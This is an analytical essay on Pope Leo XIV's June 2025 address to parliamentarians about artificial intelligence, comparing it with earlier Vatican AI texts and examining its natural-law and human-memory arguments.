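# Pope Leo XIV's Address to Parliamentarians on Artificial Intelligence, 21 June 2025

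## What the Vatican had said about AI before June 2025

On 21 June 2025 Pope Leo XIV spoke at the Vatican to legislators from 68 countries who had come to Rome for a conference of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments. Part of his speech was about artificial intelligence, which he called a tool for the good of human beings. Leo had been pope for six weeks, but the Vatican had worked on AI for more than five years. It had already produced a set of voluntary principles, a papal speech to the G7, a law for its own territory and a long doctrinal note.

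### The Holy See and its documents

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, headed by the pope. Under international law, it can hold diplomatic relations with states. Vatican City State is the small territory in Rome that exists to keep the Holy See independent of other governments. People call both "the Vatican", but the distinction matters for AI because the City State has legislated on the subject, while the Holy See has mostly issued teachings on it.

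The Vatican's teaching on AI comes in documents of unequal weight, none of which binds a state. An encyclical is a formal letter from the pope to the whole Church, and often to everyone. Leo published his first, on AI, in May 2026. An address is a speech to a particular audience and ranks below an encyclical. A departmental note comes from one or more dicasteries, the Vatican's ministries. Their heads sign it, and the pope may do no more than approve it and order its publication.

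The Second Vatican Council (1962–65) told Catholics to judge what a pope intends from the kind of document, how often he repeats a teaching and how he phrases it. A statement in a minor speech can therefore gain weight if popes keep repeating it, as they have with the statement that AI is a tool.

### From the Rome Call to the G7

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body best known for its work on medical ethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, the first signatories were the academy itself, Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry.

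The Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* lists the six principles the signatories agreed on. Transparency meant that AI systems must in principle be explainable. Inclusion meant taking everyone's needs into account so that everyone can benefit. Responsibility applied to those who design and deploy AI, and impartiality ruled out creating bias or acting on it. The other two principles were reliability, and security and privacy. The wording has since become stricter in places. The Rome Call for AI Ethics website now replaces the 2020 text's "responsibility" with "accountability", defined as meaning that someone must always answer for what a machine does. This is an improvement, because an outsider can check whether a company has named a person who answers for a system, but can hardly check whether its designers "proceed with responsibility".

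Nobody enforces the principles in the Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), which its sponsors described as a step towards a common understanding and a shared language. Fortune (2020) expected that critics might find it vague and short of enforcement mechanisms, and noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed. The criticism is fair, since a signatory that breaks a principle risks only some embarrassment. But the Vatican did get large companies to agree to a text that, as Catholic News Agency reported, appeals to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so a signatory need not share the Church's theology.

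Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, later defended that approach in a speech at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy on 14 June 2024. He argued that people who cannot agree on a single set of global values can still find shared principles for settling particular dilemmas. The speech made him the first pope to address the G7, as ABC News' *Pope Francis becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven* (2024) reported. Francis's speech is the only source that Leo's 2025 address cites for its passage on AI.

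In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Francis (2024) called AI "above all else a tool", whose benefits and harms depend on its use. He gave the example of the flints our ancestors sharpened, which they used both to cut hides and to kill each other. But he considered AI a distinct kind of tool. A knife is under the control of the person holding it, whereas an AI system can adapt to its task and, if its makers design it that way, make choices independently of its user. He added that neither users nor programmers will fully control whether advanced systems do good. He also said that no innovation is neutral, since every technology arranges power among people and reflects the worldview of those who built it.

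These claims are in tension. If neither the user nor the maker fully controls AI, then the harm does not depend only on how it is used. The most charitable reading is that "tool" describes what AI is (a made thing, not a person, and properly at the service of human ends), not how well anyone can control it. The speech is consistent on that reading, but the word then gives lawmakers very little guidance, and the useful content is in the qualifications.

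The most practical of these is a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine chooses among options by fixed criteria or statistical inference, but a human being can also decide, which Francis thought required practical wisdom, the *phronesis* of Greek philosophy. He concluded that people must keep control over the choices AI programs make, and that governments should ultimately ban lethal autonomous weapons: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

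Francis's main example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program predicts reoffending from the type of offence and the prisoner's behaviour, but it may also have access to data on ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis objected that the data may contain prejudices and that people can change in ways a machine cannot take into account. Better data might partly address the first objection, but no improvement in accuracy would resolve the second, because it is an objection to letting a prediction decide what happens to a person.

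Francis was less accurate about the technology. He told the G7 that generative AI searches big data for information and rearranges what it finds, without developing new analyses or concepts. Language models instead produce text from patterns learned in training, and need not look anything up. Within months, the Vatican's doctrinal office described AI systems that suggest solutions their programmers had not anticipated. Little of Francis's moral argument depends on the error, except his worry that students who rely on such systems will only repeat received ideas.

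He closed by saying that everyone should make good use of AI, but that "the onus is on politics" to create the conditions for it.

### A law and a doctrinal note

One very small government answered within the year. Vatican City State presented its AI guidelines as a response to Francis's appeal at the G7. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State adopted them by decree on 16 December 2024; Tridente (2025), in *Vatican also has guidelines on artificial intelligence*, explains that this commission exercises the legislative function there. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) came into force on 1 January 2025. Article 4 prohibits the use of AI systems that:

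- draw general conclusions about human nature, with discriminatory effects on a person;
- manipulate people subliminally in ways liable to cause physical or psychological harm;
- shut people with disabilities out of AI and its functions;
- create social inequalities through the processing of data, degrading human dignity;
- compromise the City State's security and public order, or encourage crime;
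- pursue aims contrary to the pope's mission, the integrity of the Church or the proper work of the City State's government;
- conflict with anything else in the guidelines.

The last item turns the rules in the other articles into prohibitions. Under article 12, courts may use AI only to organise and simplify their work and to search case law and scholarship. Only the judge may interpret the law, weigh the evidence and issue rulings. Article 10 makes the human official solely responsible for any administrative act in which AI played a part, and article 7 requires the label "IA" on AI-made texts, images and music. Some of this clearly comes from the G7 speech, in which Francis warned against drawing "anthropological" deductions from a program's output and expressed concern about software in the courtroom. The ban on subliminal manipulation resembles one in the European Union's AI Act, and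 the decree's definition of an AI system closely follows the Act's.

The decree is thin as legislation. None of its fifteen articles sets out penalties, and a phrase like "social inequalities" would give a court little guidance. The commission left the detail to implementing laws, due within twelve months. The president of the City State's government, Sister Raffaella Petrini, later appointed five officials to draft them, according to Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The decree covers the City State's government, staff, courts and contractors. It does not cover the whole Roman Curia, the Holy See's own administration, as Catholic World Report's *A look at Vatican City's new artificial intelligence law* (2025) pointed out. Leo approved an AI commission spanning the Curia's departments (dicasteries) only in May 2026, according to the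 Vatican's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026). Unlike a papal speech to parliamentarians, however, the decree is legally binding, and a Vatican judge who let software weigh the evidence would violate it.

Four weeks after the decree took effect, the Vatican's dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education published *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a 117-paragraph note on artificial and human intelligence. The doctrinal office has often used such notes to correct errors or reaffirm contested teachings, but *AI and the Vatican* observes that this one has a different purpose. Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, describes it as a summary that brings together what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI. The Vatican also explains in the note why it thinks AI is not really intelligent.

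The dicasteries argue that "intelligence" means different things when applied to humans and to AI. In human beings, they write, it belongs to the whole person. It includes both the direct grasp of a truth and step-by-step reasoning, a distinction they take from Thomas Aquinas, and it grows through a body, emotions, relationships and a moral life. AI researchers use the word functionally, for the ability to produce the right output. The dicasteries give the example of the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. On their argument, producing the right output does not show that a machine has a mind. They conclude that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think".

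*Antiqua et Nova* says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open that it might one day. But a footnote rules this out by saying that even if a future artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task within human reach, appeared truly intelligent, it would remain merely functional. This seems closer to a definition than a finding about machines, since no test result could count against it, however far AI advances. It will not persuade a reader who thinks that a mind simply is a set of functions. The dicasteries call that view reductive, but their reply rests on a Christian account of the person that such a reader does not share.

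The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* gives a moral reason not to equate human intelligence with AI. People who do so may come to value each other by the work they can do, which would harm the unborn, the unconscious and the frail old. Catholic teaching holds that human dignity is the worth a person has simply by existing. The worry is reasonable, but the note overstates the link, because someone can hold a functional theory of the mind and still believe that a patient in a coma matters as much as anyone else.

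The passages on responsibility depend less on theology. In paragraph 41, the dicasteries extend moral judgment from a technology's ends to its means and to the view of the human person built into it, because products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators. In paragraph 44, they say that only persons can be fully responsible for an outcome, but that deep neural networks make it hard to see how a system reached its result, and so hard to tell who is to blame when it goes wrong. They want ultimate responsibility to rest with the human decision-makers, with accountability at every stage. This sets a goal for a liability regime without explaining how to divide the blame between, say, a hospital and the company that sold it a diagnostic system.

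In paragraph 45, the dicasteries write that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them, but that people may become less able to keep these systems serving human purposes as models learn more independently. Many AI safety researchers would dispute the first claim, because training can leave a system with aims that nobody intended, but the second is close to their own concern. Elsewhere in the note, the dicasteries say that the danger of an "existential risk" demands serious attention, though they regard misuse by malicious people as the more immediate problem.

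Developers promise that AI will take over mundane tasks, but paragraph 67 of *Antiqua et Nova* says workers frequently have to adapt to the speed and demands of machines, when the machines ought to support them. Workers can lose skills, come under automated surveillance and be left with rigid, repetitive jobs. The document grants that AI can also raise productivity and create new jobs. It criticizes "current approaches to the technology", which leaves room for better ones, and it says AI should assist human judgment without replacing it.

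### Leo XIV's first weeks

Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. Two days later, in *Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, Leo XIV (2025) said he had chosen his name mainly because Leo XIII had addressed the social question in the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* during the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now faced "another industrial revolution" and developments in AI that challenged the defence of "human dignity, justice and labour".

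*Rerum Novarum*, published in 1891, dealt with the conditions of the working classes. Crux (2025) notes that many credit it with laying out the framework of modern Catholic social doctrine, the Church's teaching on society, politics and the economy. *Antiqua et Nova* had opened with the nature of intelligence, whereas Leo XIV began with workers and justice, on which parliaments regularly legislate. He also responded to AI sooner than Leo XIII had responded to industrialisation. ChatGPT was less than three years old, while factories had been changing European labour for about a century when *Rerum Novarum* appeared.

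Leo XIV's fullest statement on AI before he met the legislators was a message, dated 17 June, to a conference in Rome on AI, ethics and corporate governance. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Palantir all sent representatives, according to KVIA, and the second day took place in the Apostolic Palace. In *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) quoted Francis's description of AI as "above all else a tool" and added that tools draw much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who use them. He left out Francis's next point, that this tool can make choices independently of its user. That point may have been more relevant to an audience of AI developers, since a system's independence depends largely on how they build it.

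The rest of the message relies on *Antiqua et Nova*. Leo asked the participants to judge AI by its effect on the whole person, intellectual and spiritual as well as material. He wrote that access to data, however extensive, is not intelligence, because intelligence involves openness to life's ultimate questions. Leo's own emphasis was on the young. He wrote that no generation had ever had such quick access to so much information, and he was concerned about what AI might do to children's "intellectual and neurological development". He offered no evidence of harm and proposed no rule, but he called for an ethical framework for governing AI.

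Fortune (2025) wrote that Leo was pressing governments and companies for ethical oversight of AI, although the Vatican has no regulatory power. The Vatican released the message on 20 June. The next morning, Leo addressed members of parliaments, who have the power to regulate AI.

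## The audience of 21 June 2025 and what the Pope said

The legislators had come to Rome for the Second Parliamentary Conference on Interfaith Dialogue, not to discuss AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) and the Italian Parliament organised the conference with support from Religions for Peace, an international interfaith organisation. The theme was "Strengthening trust and embracing hope for our common future". Participants met in the Italian Parliament's chambers and discussed religious hatred, minority rights, women in public life and education for peace.

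Published dates for the conference differ by a day. The IPU's press release, *Parliamentarians worldwide unite in Rome* (2025), gives 19 to 20 June, while its full report, *Second Parliamentary Conference on Interfaith Dialogue* (2025), gives 19 to 21 June because it counts the papal audience on 21 June as part of the event. The working sessions took two days, and Chungong opened the closing ceremony on 20 June (*Speech by Mr. Martin Chungong, IPU Secretary General*, 2025).

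The attendance figures differ, probably because they count different things. The IPU reported over 600 members of parliament and international experts from close to 100 countries. Leo greeted parliamentary delegations from 68 countries, a count that excludes the UN officials, academics and religious leaders who also came. Tulia Ackson, the IPU's president, told the conference that closed airspace in the Middle East had kept several parliamentarians and panellists from reaching Rome.

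The audience took place in the Hall of Benediction in the Apostolic Palace, and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, attended. It was part of the Jubilee of Governments, the two days of the Catholic Holy Year for people in public office, which AsiaNews' *Leo XIV* (2025) dates to 21 and 22 June. Leo spoke in English, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV tells politicians that AI should serve human beings*.

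Some coverage confused the interfaith conference with the one on AI and corporate governance, which met in Rome on the same two days. Shelton (2025), in *Pope Leo warns leaders about pitfalls of AI*, wrote that Leo had welcomed the parliamentary delegations to the AI conference. The article also mixed lines from the address with lines from Leo's message of 17 June, including remarks he did not make to the legislators, on children's development and on mistaking access to data for intelligence.

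### What the legislators had already agreed about AI

During the general debate at the interfaith conference, speakers saw uses for AI in contact between religions, such as machine translation. But they also argued for "judicious AI legislation" that would keep the human factor central and make reliable information as easy to find as falsehood. One panel warned that AI could spread Western norms at the expense of other cultures.

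The conference's final declaration, the IPU's *Rome Communiqué* (2025), contains fifteen recommendations to parliaments, one of which covers AI. It encourages them to counter disinformation and online hate speech, and to advocate "robust regulation" so that digital platforms and AI uphold democratic values, human rights and public trust. It also refers them to the IPU's charter on the ethics of science and technology. The recommendation is not binding and "robust" is vague, but the participants had asked for regulation before they met the Pope, since the IPU press release describing the communiqué refers to the audience as a future event.

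### Charity, wealth and natural law

Leo XIV (2025) began *Audience with Members of Parliament on the occasion of the Jubilee* by citing Pius XI's 1927 description of politics as "the highest form of charity". He explained that because political life serves society and the common good, it can be seen as an act of Christian love, which is never only a theory. He offered the legislators three considerations, on the common good, religious freedom and AI.

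On the common good, he told them to protect the whole community, especially vulnerable and marginalised people, independently of any special interest. His example was the "unacceptable disproportion" between the immense wealth of a few and the world's poor, for which he cited *Rerum Novarum*. He argued that this imbalance produces lasting injustice, which readily leads to violence and sooner or later to war, and that a fair distribution of resources serves peace at home and abroad. He gave no evidence that inequality leads to war in this way, and the argument is surely too simple as a general account of why wars start.

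He also did not connect wealth with AI, though two Vatican departments had done so in *Antiqua et Nova*, which warned that replacing workers with AI risked "disproportionate benefit for the few at the price of the impoverishment of many". When Leo explained his choice of name in May, he listed labour among the things AI threatened. Six weeks later, speaking to the people who write employment law, he did not mention jobs in the passage on AI.

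Of the subjects Leo addressed, religious freedom was the closest to the conference's theme. He asked politicians to create the conditions for it and for respectful encounters between religious communities. He called belief in God an immense source of good and truth. He also drew on Augustine's idea of moving from selfish love of oneself to a generous love grounded in God, which Augustine considered essential to a society whose basic law is charity.

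Leo's listeners belonged to different religions and could not all be expected to start from Augustine. He then looked for "an element that unites everyone" and proposed natural law, the moral principles that, in Catholic teaching, hold for everyone and that reason can know from human nature. He quoted Cicero, a pre-Christian author, on a single eternal law that neither the Senate nor the people can abolish and that is the same in Rome and Athens. For Leo, natural law is the compass for "legislating and acting", particularly on pressing ethical issues concerning "personal life and privacy".

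"Privacy" here probably refers to personal intimacy, since the Italian text, *Discorso del Santo Padre Leone XIV ai parlamentari in occasione del Giubileo* (2025), has "la sfera dell'intimità personale" (the sphere of personal intimacy). English-speaking readers may instead take the word to mean data protection, which would bring the sentence close to AI. Catholic News Agency noted that natural law arguments have been prominent in debates over abortion, euthanasia and same-sex marriage, among other issues. Leo named none of these, but they fit the Italian wording much better than data protection does.

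He closed this part with the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which he called part of humanity's cultural heritage. He said it could help restore dignity to people who feel that others disregard their inner life and conscience. The parliamentarians had cited the Declaration more concretely in their IPU communiqué, as a source in international law for the right to hold and change a belief.

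### The passage on AI

Leo introduced AI as a major challenge to the degree of civilisation the world has reached and to the legislators' goals. He said AI "will certainly be of great help to society", provided that its use does not undermine the identity and dignity of the human person or people's fundamental freedoms. The word "certainly" is odd because the benefit depends on that condition. He can defend the weaker claim that AI will help if people use it well.

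The condition concerns AI's "employment", meaning its use. The Pope did not discuss how companies design and train these systems, although *Antiqua et Nova* extends moral judgment to design. The Catholic News Service report on the US bishops' website, USCCB's *Political leaders must fix wealth gap, promote religious freedom, pope says* (2025), describes him as asking politicians to help guide AI development, which goes a little beyond what he said.

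Leo then said, in the address's best-known line, that AI "functions as a tool for the good of human beings ...". The line is about what AI ought to be for. As a description of how people use AI, it would be false, since some use it for fraud. This is clearer in the Italian, where AI "ha la sua funzione" in being such a tool, meaning that this is its proper purpose.

The official translations differ in how the line ends. In Leo XIV's Italian text, AI is not there to diminish the human being "né per definirne la sconfitta", roughly "nor to spell his defeat". The French version, *Discours du Pape Léon XIV aux parlementaires à l'occasion du Jubilé* (2025), has "en provoquer la perte", to bring about his ruin. The Spanish version, *Discurso del Santo Padre León XIV a los participantes en el Jubileo* (2025), has both defeat and replacement. Malay Mail (2025) and Shelton quote another English variant,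 "or even to replace them". The official English is most likely what the audience heard, since Leo was speaking English and Catholic News Agency quotes the same wording. But in Italian and French the line contains no objection to *replacing* people, so the phrase is weak support for an argument about, say, automation.

Leo next asked for attention and foresight in planning "healthy, fair and sound lifestyles", especially for the young. Here, too, the English loses some meaning, because where it has "sound", the Italian, French and Spanish texts have "sicuri", "sûrs" and "seguros", which mean safe or secure. Legislators know how to regulate safety, but it is hard to know what a "sound" lifestyle would require of them. In any version, Leo did not specify which dangers to young people he had in mind, and he suggested no age limit or rule for schools.

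He then said that personal life is worth more than any algorithm, and that social relationships need room to develop far beyond the limited patterns a "soulless machine" can pre-package. He acknowledged that AI can store millions of data points and answer many questions in seconds, but he described its memory as "static", whereas human memory is creative and dynamic and joins past, present and future in a search for meaning. This contrast supports his claim that AI should not replace people, because in his view it could not do so even if it answered every question correctly.

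Leo said what he wanted from his listeners only at the end of the passage. Politics "cannot ignore a challenge of this magnitude", he said, and must respond to the many citizens who "rightly look with both confidence and concern" at the new digital culture. By saying "rightly", he endorsed both confidence and concern, but he did not say how politicians should weigh them against each other.

He finished with Thomas More, the English statesman whom Henry VIII executed for refusing to recognise the king as head of the Church in England. John Paul II had proposed More as a model for politicians in 2000. Leo called More "a perfect servant of the state precisely because of his faith" and a martyr for the primacy of conscience. He drew no lesson about AI from More, whose example bears more directly on the earlier passages about conscience and about a law that no ruler can change.

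### Two paraphrases to avoid

Leo said that AI is meant to help human beings, "not to replace them". He did not mention human judgment, though people sometimes summarise the speech as saying that AI must not replace it. That wording comes from the Vatican document *Antiqua et Nova*, which says in a paragraph about work that AI should "assist, not replace, human judgment". The difference matters to legislators because a rule protecting human judgment is fairly easy to imagine, such as one requiring a judge to decide a case or a doctor to choose a treatment. Leo's phrase covers far more, possibly including workers, teachers and friends, so it is much harder to turn into a rule.

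Another summary wrongly reports Leo as saying that natural law must govern AI. He discussed natural law under religious freedom, and the issues he singled out there concern "personal life and privacy". He then discussed the Universal Declaration, and only after that moved to AI, with the words "This brings us to a third consideration". The English wording suggests a closer link than the Italian, "E veniamo alla terza considerazione" ("And we come to the third consideration").

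The mistake is easy to make from *Pope Leo and participants of the Parliamentary Conference on Interfaith Dialogue*, published by PaRD, a partnership of religious and development organisations. It includes a long quotation from the speech that skips from the sentence on natural law to "Our personal life has greater value than any algorithm", with an ellipsis between them. The ellipsis replaces the paragraph on human rights and the opening of the AI passage, including the sentence about AI as a tool, so the quotation reads like a single argument about algorithms.

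The summary is plausible as an inference. Leo called natural law a compass for legislating in general, which includes legislating on AI, so he would very likely apply natural law to AI. But anyone who says so should present it as a conclusion drawn from the speech.

### Beside the Rome Call and *Antiqua et Nova*

The address is much less specific than the two main Vatican texts that came before it.

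| | Address of June 2025 | Rome Call (2020) | *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Legislators from 68 countries | Companies, governments and institutions willing to sign | Especially parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but also a wider public |
| Legal force | None | None; signatories make a voluntary commitment | None for states; a doctrinal note that the pope approved |
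| Principles | Human identity and dignity, fundamental freedoms, the good of human beings | Transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, security and privacy | Human dignity, the common good, human responsibility, action at the proper level of society |
| Measures | Attention, foresight and a political response | New regulation for higher-risk technologies, a possible "duty of explanation", changes to school curricula | Accountability rules, regulation of AI-made fakes, oversight of surveillance, a ban on autonomous weapons |

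The Vatican's Rome Call asks for new forms of regulation, especially for technologies that are more likely to affect human rights, such as facial recognition. It also says people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and suggests a duty to explain the logic and purpose of an algorithm's decisions. A parliament could write either requirement into law without much difficulty.

Vatican departments wrote *Antiqua et Nova* mainly for people who raise children and pass on the faith, but it asks more of governments than Leo asked of legislators. It calls for regulatory frameworks that hold all legal entities accountable for their use of AI and its consequences. It also calls for careful regulation of AI-generated fake media and for regulators to watch for excessive surveillance. It says that AI should never make decisions about a patient's treatment, and it repeats Francis's call to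 prohibit autonomous weapons.

Leo did not propose any laws to the parliamentarians. He did not ask for a regulator, a liability rule or a treaty, and he did not distinguish high-risk uses of AI from harmless ones. He did not mention autonomous weapons, though he cited the G7 speech in which Francis urged governments to ban them.

Leo had some reason to speak generally, since this was a short speech at a ceremonial audience, AI was one of its three subjects, and his listeners came from dozens of legal systems. Any particular liability regime he recommended would probably have been wrong for many of them. But brevity is only a partial excuse, since the parliamentarians had asked for regulation in a single item of their communiqué. Leo's more general wording gave almost nobody in the hall a reason to object, but it also gave them little to act on. A legislator who wanted to ban facial recognition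 in public places and one who wanted no new rules at all could both have quoted him.

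## The arguments from natural law and from human memory

Leo gave the legislators two arguments to use when writing laws. He argued that natural law can guide lawmakers who do not share a religion, and that AI should not replace people, whose memory is nothing like a machine's. Each argument takes up only a few sentences of the speech, so much of the reasoning has to come from the tradition behind it.

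### From shared reason to legislation

The argument from natural law has three steps:

1. Legislators of different faiths need a shared reference point, and it should not rule out the transcendent in advance.
2. Natural law holds for everyone, and people can know it by reason, without accepting a particular revelation.
3. Legislators can therefore take their bearings from natural law when they make laws.

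Leo XIV described natural law as "acknowledged as valid in all times and places" and said that the most convincing argument for it is found in nature itself. The International Theological Commission's *In Search of a Universal Ethic* (2009) defends the idea at greater length. The commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office, writes that natural law rests on the reason all human beings share and can therefore be a basis for cooperation among people of good will, whatever their religion.

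Leo's claim that natural law is universally "acknowledged" is historically false, since philosophers have disputed natural law since antiquity. This matters because legislators need a reference point they all accept, and a principle can be valid for everyone even though many people reject it. It is more defensible to claim that everyone *could* come to acknowledge natural law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002), Thomas Aquinas held that all human beings have a core of practical knowledge, though its implications can be hard to work out and strong emotion can stop people from acting on it.

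According to the same entry, Aquinas treats natural law as part of God's providence, so an atheist or agnostic cannot accept the whole theory. But an atheist can know that murder is wrong without agreeing about where the prohibition comes from, and philosophers such as Philippa Foot have developed versions of natural law that do not depend on God. Leo's argument requires agreement only on such moral norms, not on their source.

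### What Leo left out of Cicero

The passage Leo quoted from Cicero's *De Re Publica* survives because Lactantius, an early Christian writer, copied it into *The Divine Institutes*. David Fott's translation of Cicero's *On the Republic (De Republica), Books 1 and 3* (2014) includes the full passage, which differs from Leo's quotation in several ways.

Cicero wrote of "true law", which Leo's version changes to "natural law". The change makes the quotation fit the speech better, but it weakens Cicero's claim that true law is right reason, and that a senate's decree might therefore not be true law.

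Leo's ellipsis omits Cicero's concession that this law's commands and prohibitions do not move the wicked. Legislators might have found this concession useful, because it helps explain why a society needs statutes and penalties as well as moral principles.

Leo also ended the quotation just before Cicero names one god as the law's author and judge, and says that whoever disobeys it flees from himself and suffers the greatest penalties. The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* had already quoted the same passage without the line about god, though it kept "true law" and calls natural law the Creator's work a few paragraphs later. The omission in the speech makes Cicero easier for a non-believer to accept, but it also removes the line that best served Leo's other aim of keeping the transcendent in view.

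Leo kept Cicero's line that nobody need look for an interpreter of this law. This is awkward for him because the Church's own account implies that interpreters are necessary. The International Theological Commission describes the Church's teaching authority as the "guarantor and interpreter" of natural law, and according to the Catechism, not everyone perceives the law's precepts clearly and immediately.

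The official English is also clumsy at the end, where it has "no law in Rome, none in Athens". Cicero meant that Rome and Athens would not have different laws.

Cicero gave these words to a character, Laelius, who is answering another, Philus. Philus argues that if nature had laid down what is just, all peoples would have the same laws, and that people obey laws because of the penalties. Leo quoted only Laelius, so his listeners did not hear that Cicero had treated the matter as a debate. Lactantius admired the passage but complained that Cicero never explained which precepts the law contains. Leo's speech doesn't explain them either, and a legislator would need to know them.

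### Aquinas's distinction and an appeal against an algorithm

In the *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent, *Question 95. Human law*), Aquinas distinguishes two ways lawmakers can derive statutes from the general precepts of natural law.

A *conclusion* follows from a principle by reasoning, as "one must not kill" follows from "one should harm nobody." A *determination* gives a general principle a particular form, as a builder gives the general idea of a house a definite shape. Natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished, for example, but a legislature has to choose the punishment. Conclusions keep some of the force of natural law, whereas determinations have only the force of human law.

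The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories* updates the builder example to a town that commissions a maternity hospital. The commission settles a few features, such as doors more than two feet high, but the architect could have designed most of the building differently.

Suppose that a public agency uses an algorithm to decide who receives a housing benefit, and it refuses a woman who qualifies. Parliament is considering a law that would give her 30 days to appeal to an official. The reasoning might run as follows:

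| Step | How it follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Those in authority should judge people fairly | The starting precept | What fairness requires in a given case |
| A person refused a benefit has a right to be heard | A conclusion, given that those who decide make mistakes | Whether the hearing comes before or after the refusal |
| The right also applies when an algorithm decides | A conclusion, since the agency is still exercising authority over her | How much automation brings a case under the law |
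| A human official hears the appeal | Disputed | Whether a second, independent program would be enough |
| She has 30 days to appeal | A determination | Any period long enough to prepare a case |

The right to be heard follows fairly easily. The woman may know that the agency has her income wrong, and few people would accept a ruling on their own lives if they could not point out such an error. The deadline is clearly a determination, since 60 days would be just as fair. But a one-hour deadline would defeat the right, much as a two-foot door would defeat the purpose of the hospital.

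The difficult step is to show that the official must be human. If a hearing is meant to correct mistakes, a second program that catches more of them would seem to serve the woman better. Defending the requirement for a human official takes a further premise, perhaps that a person must answer for the decision or that the woman is owed a hearing by someone who can understand her situation. Many Catholics would readily add such a premise, but it does not follow from fairness alone.

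Aquinas's distinction also makes the line about Rome and Athens compatible with differences in their laws. Rome can allow 30 days and Athens 60 without either breaking a common law, and New Advent's text of Aquinas gives this kind of variety as the reason peoples have different laws. Each deadline still binds because, on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a community needs some authority to settle such matters, so citizens have a moral reason to comply once it has done so, unless the law is seriously unjust.

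Natural law therefore gives parliament a reason to reject a bill that allows no appeal. It is much less useful for working out the details, which probably take up most of a committee's time.

### Three objections

People who accept natural law disagree about what it contains. Thomas Hobbes based all his laws of nature on self-preservation, whereas Aquinas recognised several basic goods, including knowledge and life in society. Even a supposed conclusion from natural law may depend on a disputed premise. The International Theological Commission, for example, presents the prohibition of abortion as a conclusion from the prohibition of homicide, which follows only if abortion is homicide.

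The commission replies that agreement is strongest on general precepts and that uncertainty grows as they are applied to particular cases. It notes that moral thinking has changed on slavery, lending at interest, duelling and the death penalty. It admits that Christian theologians sometimes used natural law too easily to justify views that later looked like products of their time. It says natural law is not a ready-made set of rules and advises people to be "modest and prudent" when they call its precepts obvious.

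This candid reply makes the theory more believable, but it is a problem for Leo. He recommended natural law particularly for "delicate and pressing ethical issues", where by the commission's account its guidance is least certain. Companion chatbots are one example. Francis told the G7 that a deep need for stable companionship can lead people to forget that AI is not another human being. Two legislators could agree that friendship is a basic human good and still disagree about whether to ban these chatbots, because one thinks they crowd out friends and the other thinks they comfort people who have none.

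Another objection, which goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore, is that facts about nature do not by themselves establish duties. It may be natural for people to favour their relatives, but it does not follow that an official should. Leo invited this objection by saying that natural law finds its best argument "in nature itself".

Defenders have two replies. The International Theological Commission argues that the gap between facts and duties arises only when people stop seeing purposes in nature. If a creator made human beings for certain ends, a description of their nature includes what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that "natural" here means "reasonable". On this view, people understand that knowledge is worth having without deducing it from a fact about the species, and they learn about human nature partly by seeing what is good for human beings.

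The reply from reason serves Leo's purpose better because legislators can accept it without believing in a creator. Someone could still deny that knowledge or friendship is good in itself, but few legislators would.

In a parliament, the most important objection to the natural law argument is that some citizens reject its premise. If legislators ban companion chatbots for frustrating a natural human good, a citizen who does not believe in such a good still has to obey. Many political philosophers, most famously John Rawls, have held that on basic questions the state owes its citizens reasons they could reasonably accept.

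The International Theological Commission replies that accepting natural law requires reason, not faith. This answers a complaint about imposing religion, but the citizen objects that reasonable people disagree about the philosophy too. A better reply is that every law, including tax law, binds some people who reject the reasons for it, and no parliament could function otherwise. But this shows only that parliament may pass contested laws, not that natural law is the "element that unites everyone" that Leo was looking for.

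Leo's supporters welcomed his appeal to natural law for different reasons. The legal scholar Matthew Cavedon, in *Pope Leo XIV Speaks on Natural Law, Human Rights, and Artificial Intelligence*, presented natural law as part of Leo's concern for unity and dialogue. The Daily Compass' *With Leo XIV, natural law finally returns* (2025) celebrated a return to Church teaching after years of neglect, including teaching on intimate life. A legislator who supports abortion rights might find the speech much more unifying on Cavedon's reading than on the Daily Compass' reading.

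### Agreeing about rights without agreeing why

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain suggested another way for people with different beliefs to cooperate. V. Bradley Lewis, a fellow of the Institute for Human Ecology, recounts that when someone asked Maritain how people had agreed on the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, he replied that they could agree on them "provided no one asks us why". Maritain was a student of Aquinas, but according to First Things' *Human Dignity, Human Rights*, he quickly saw that agreement on a common philosophy was impossible.

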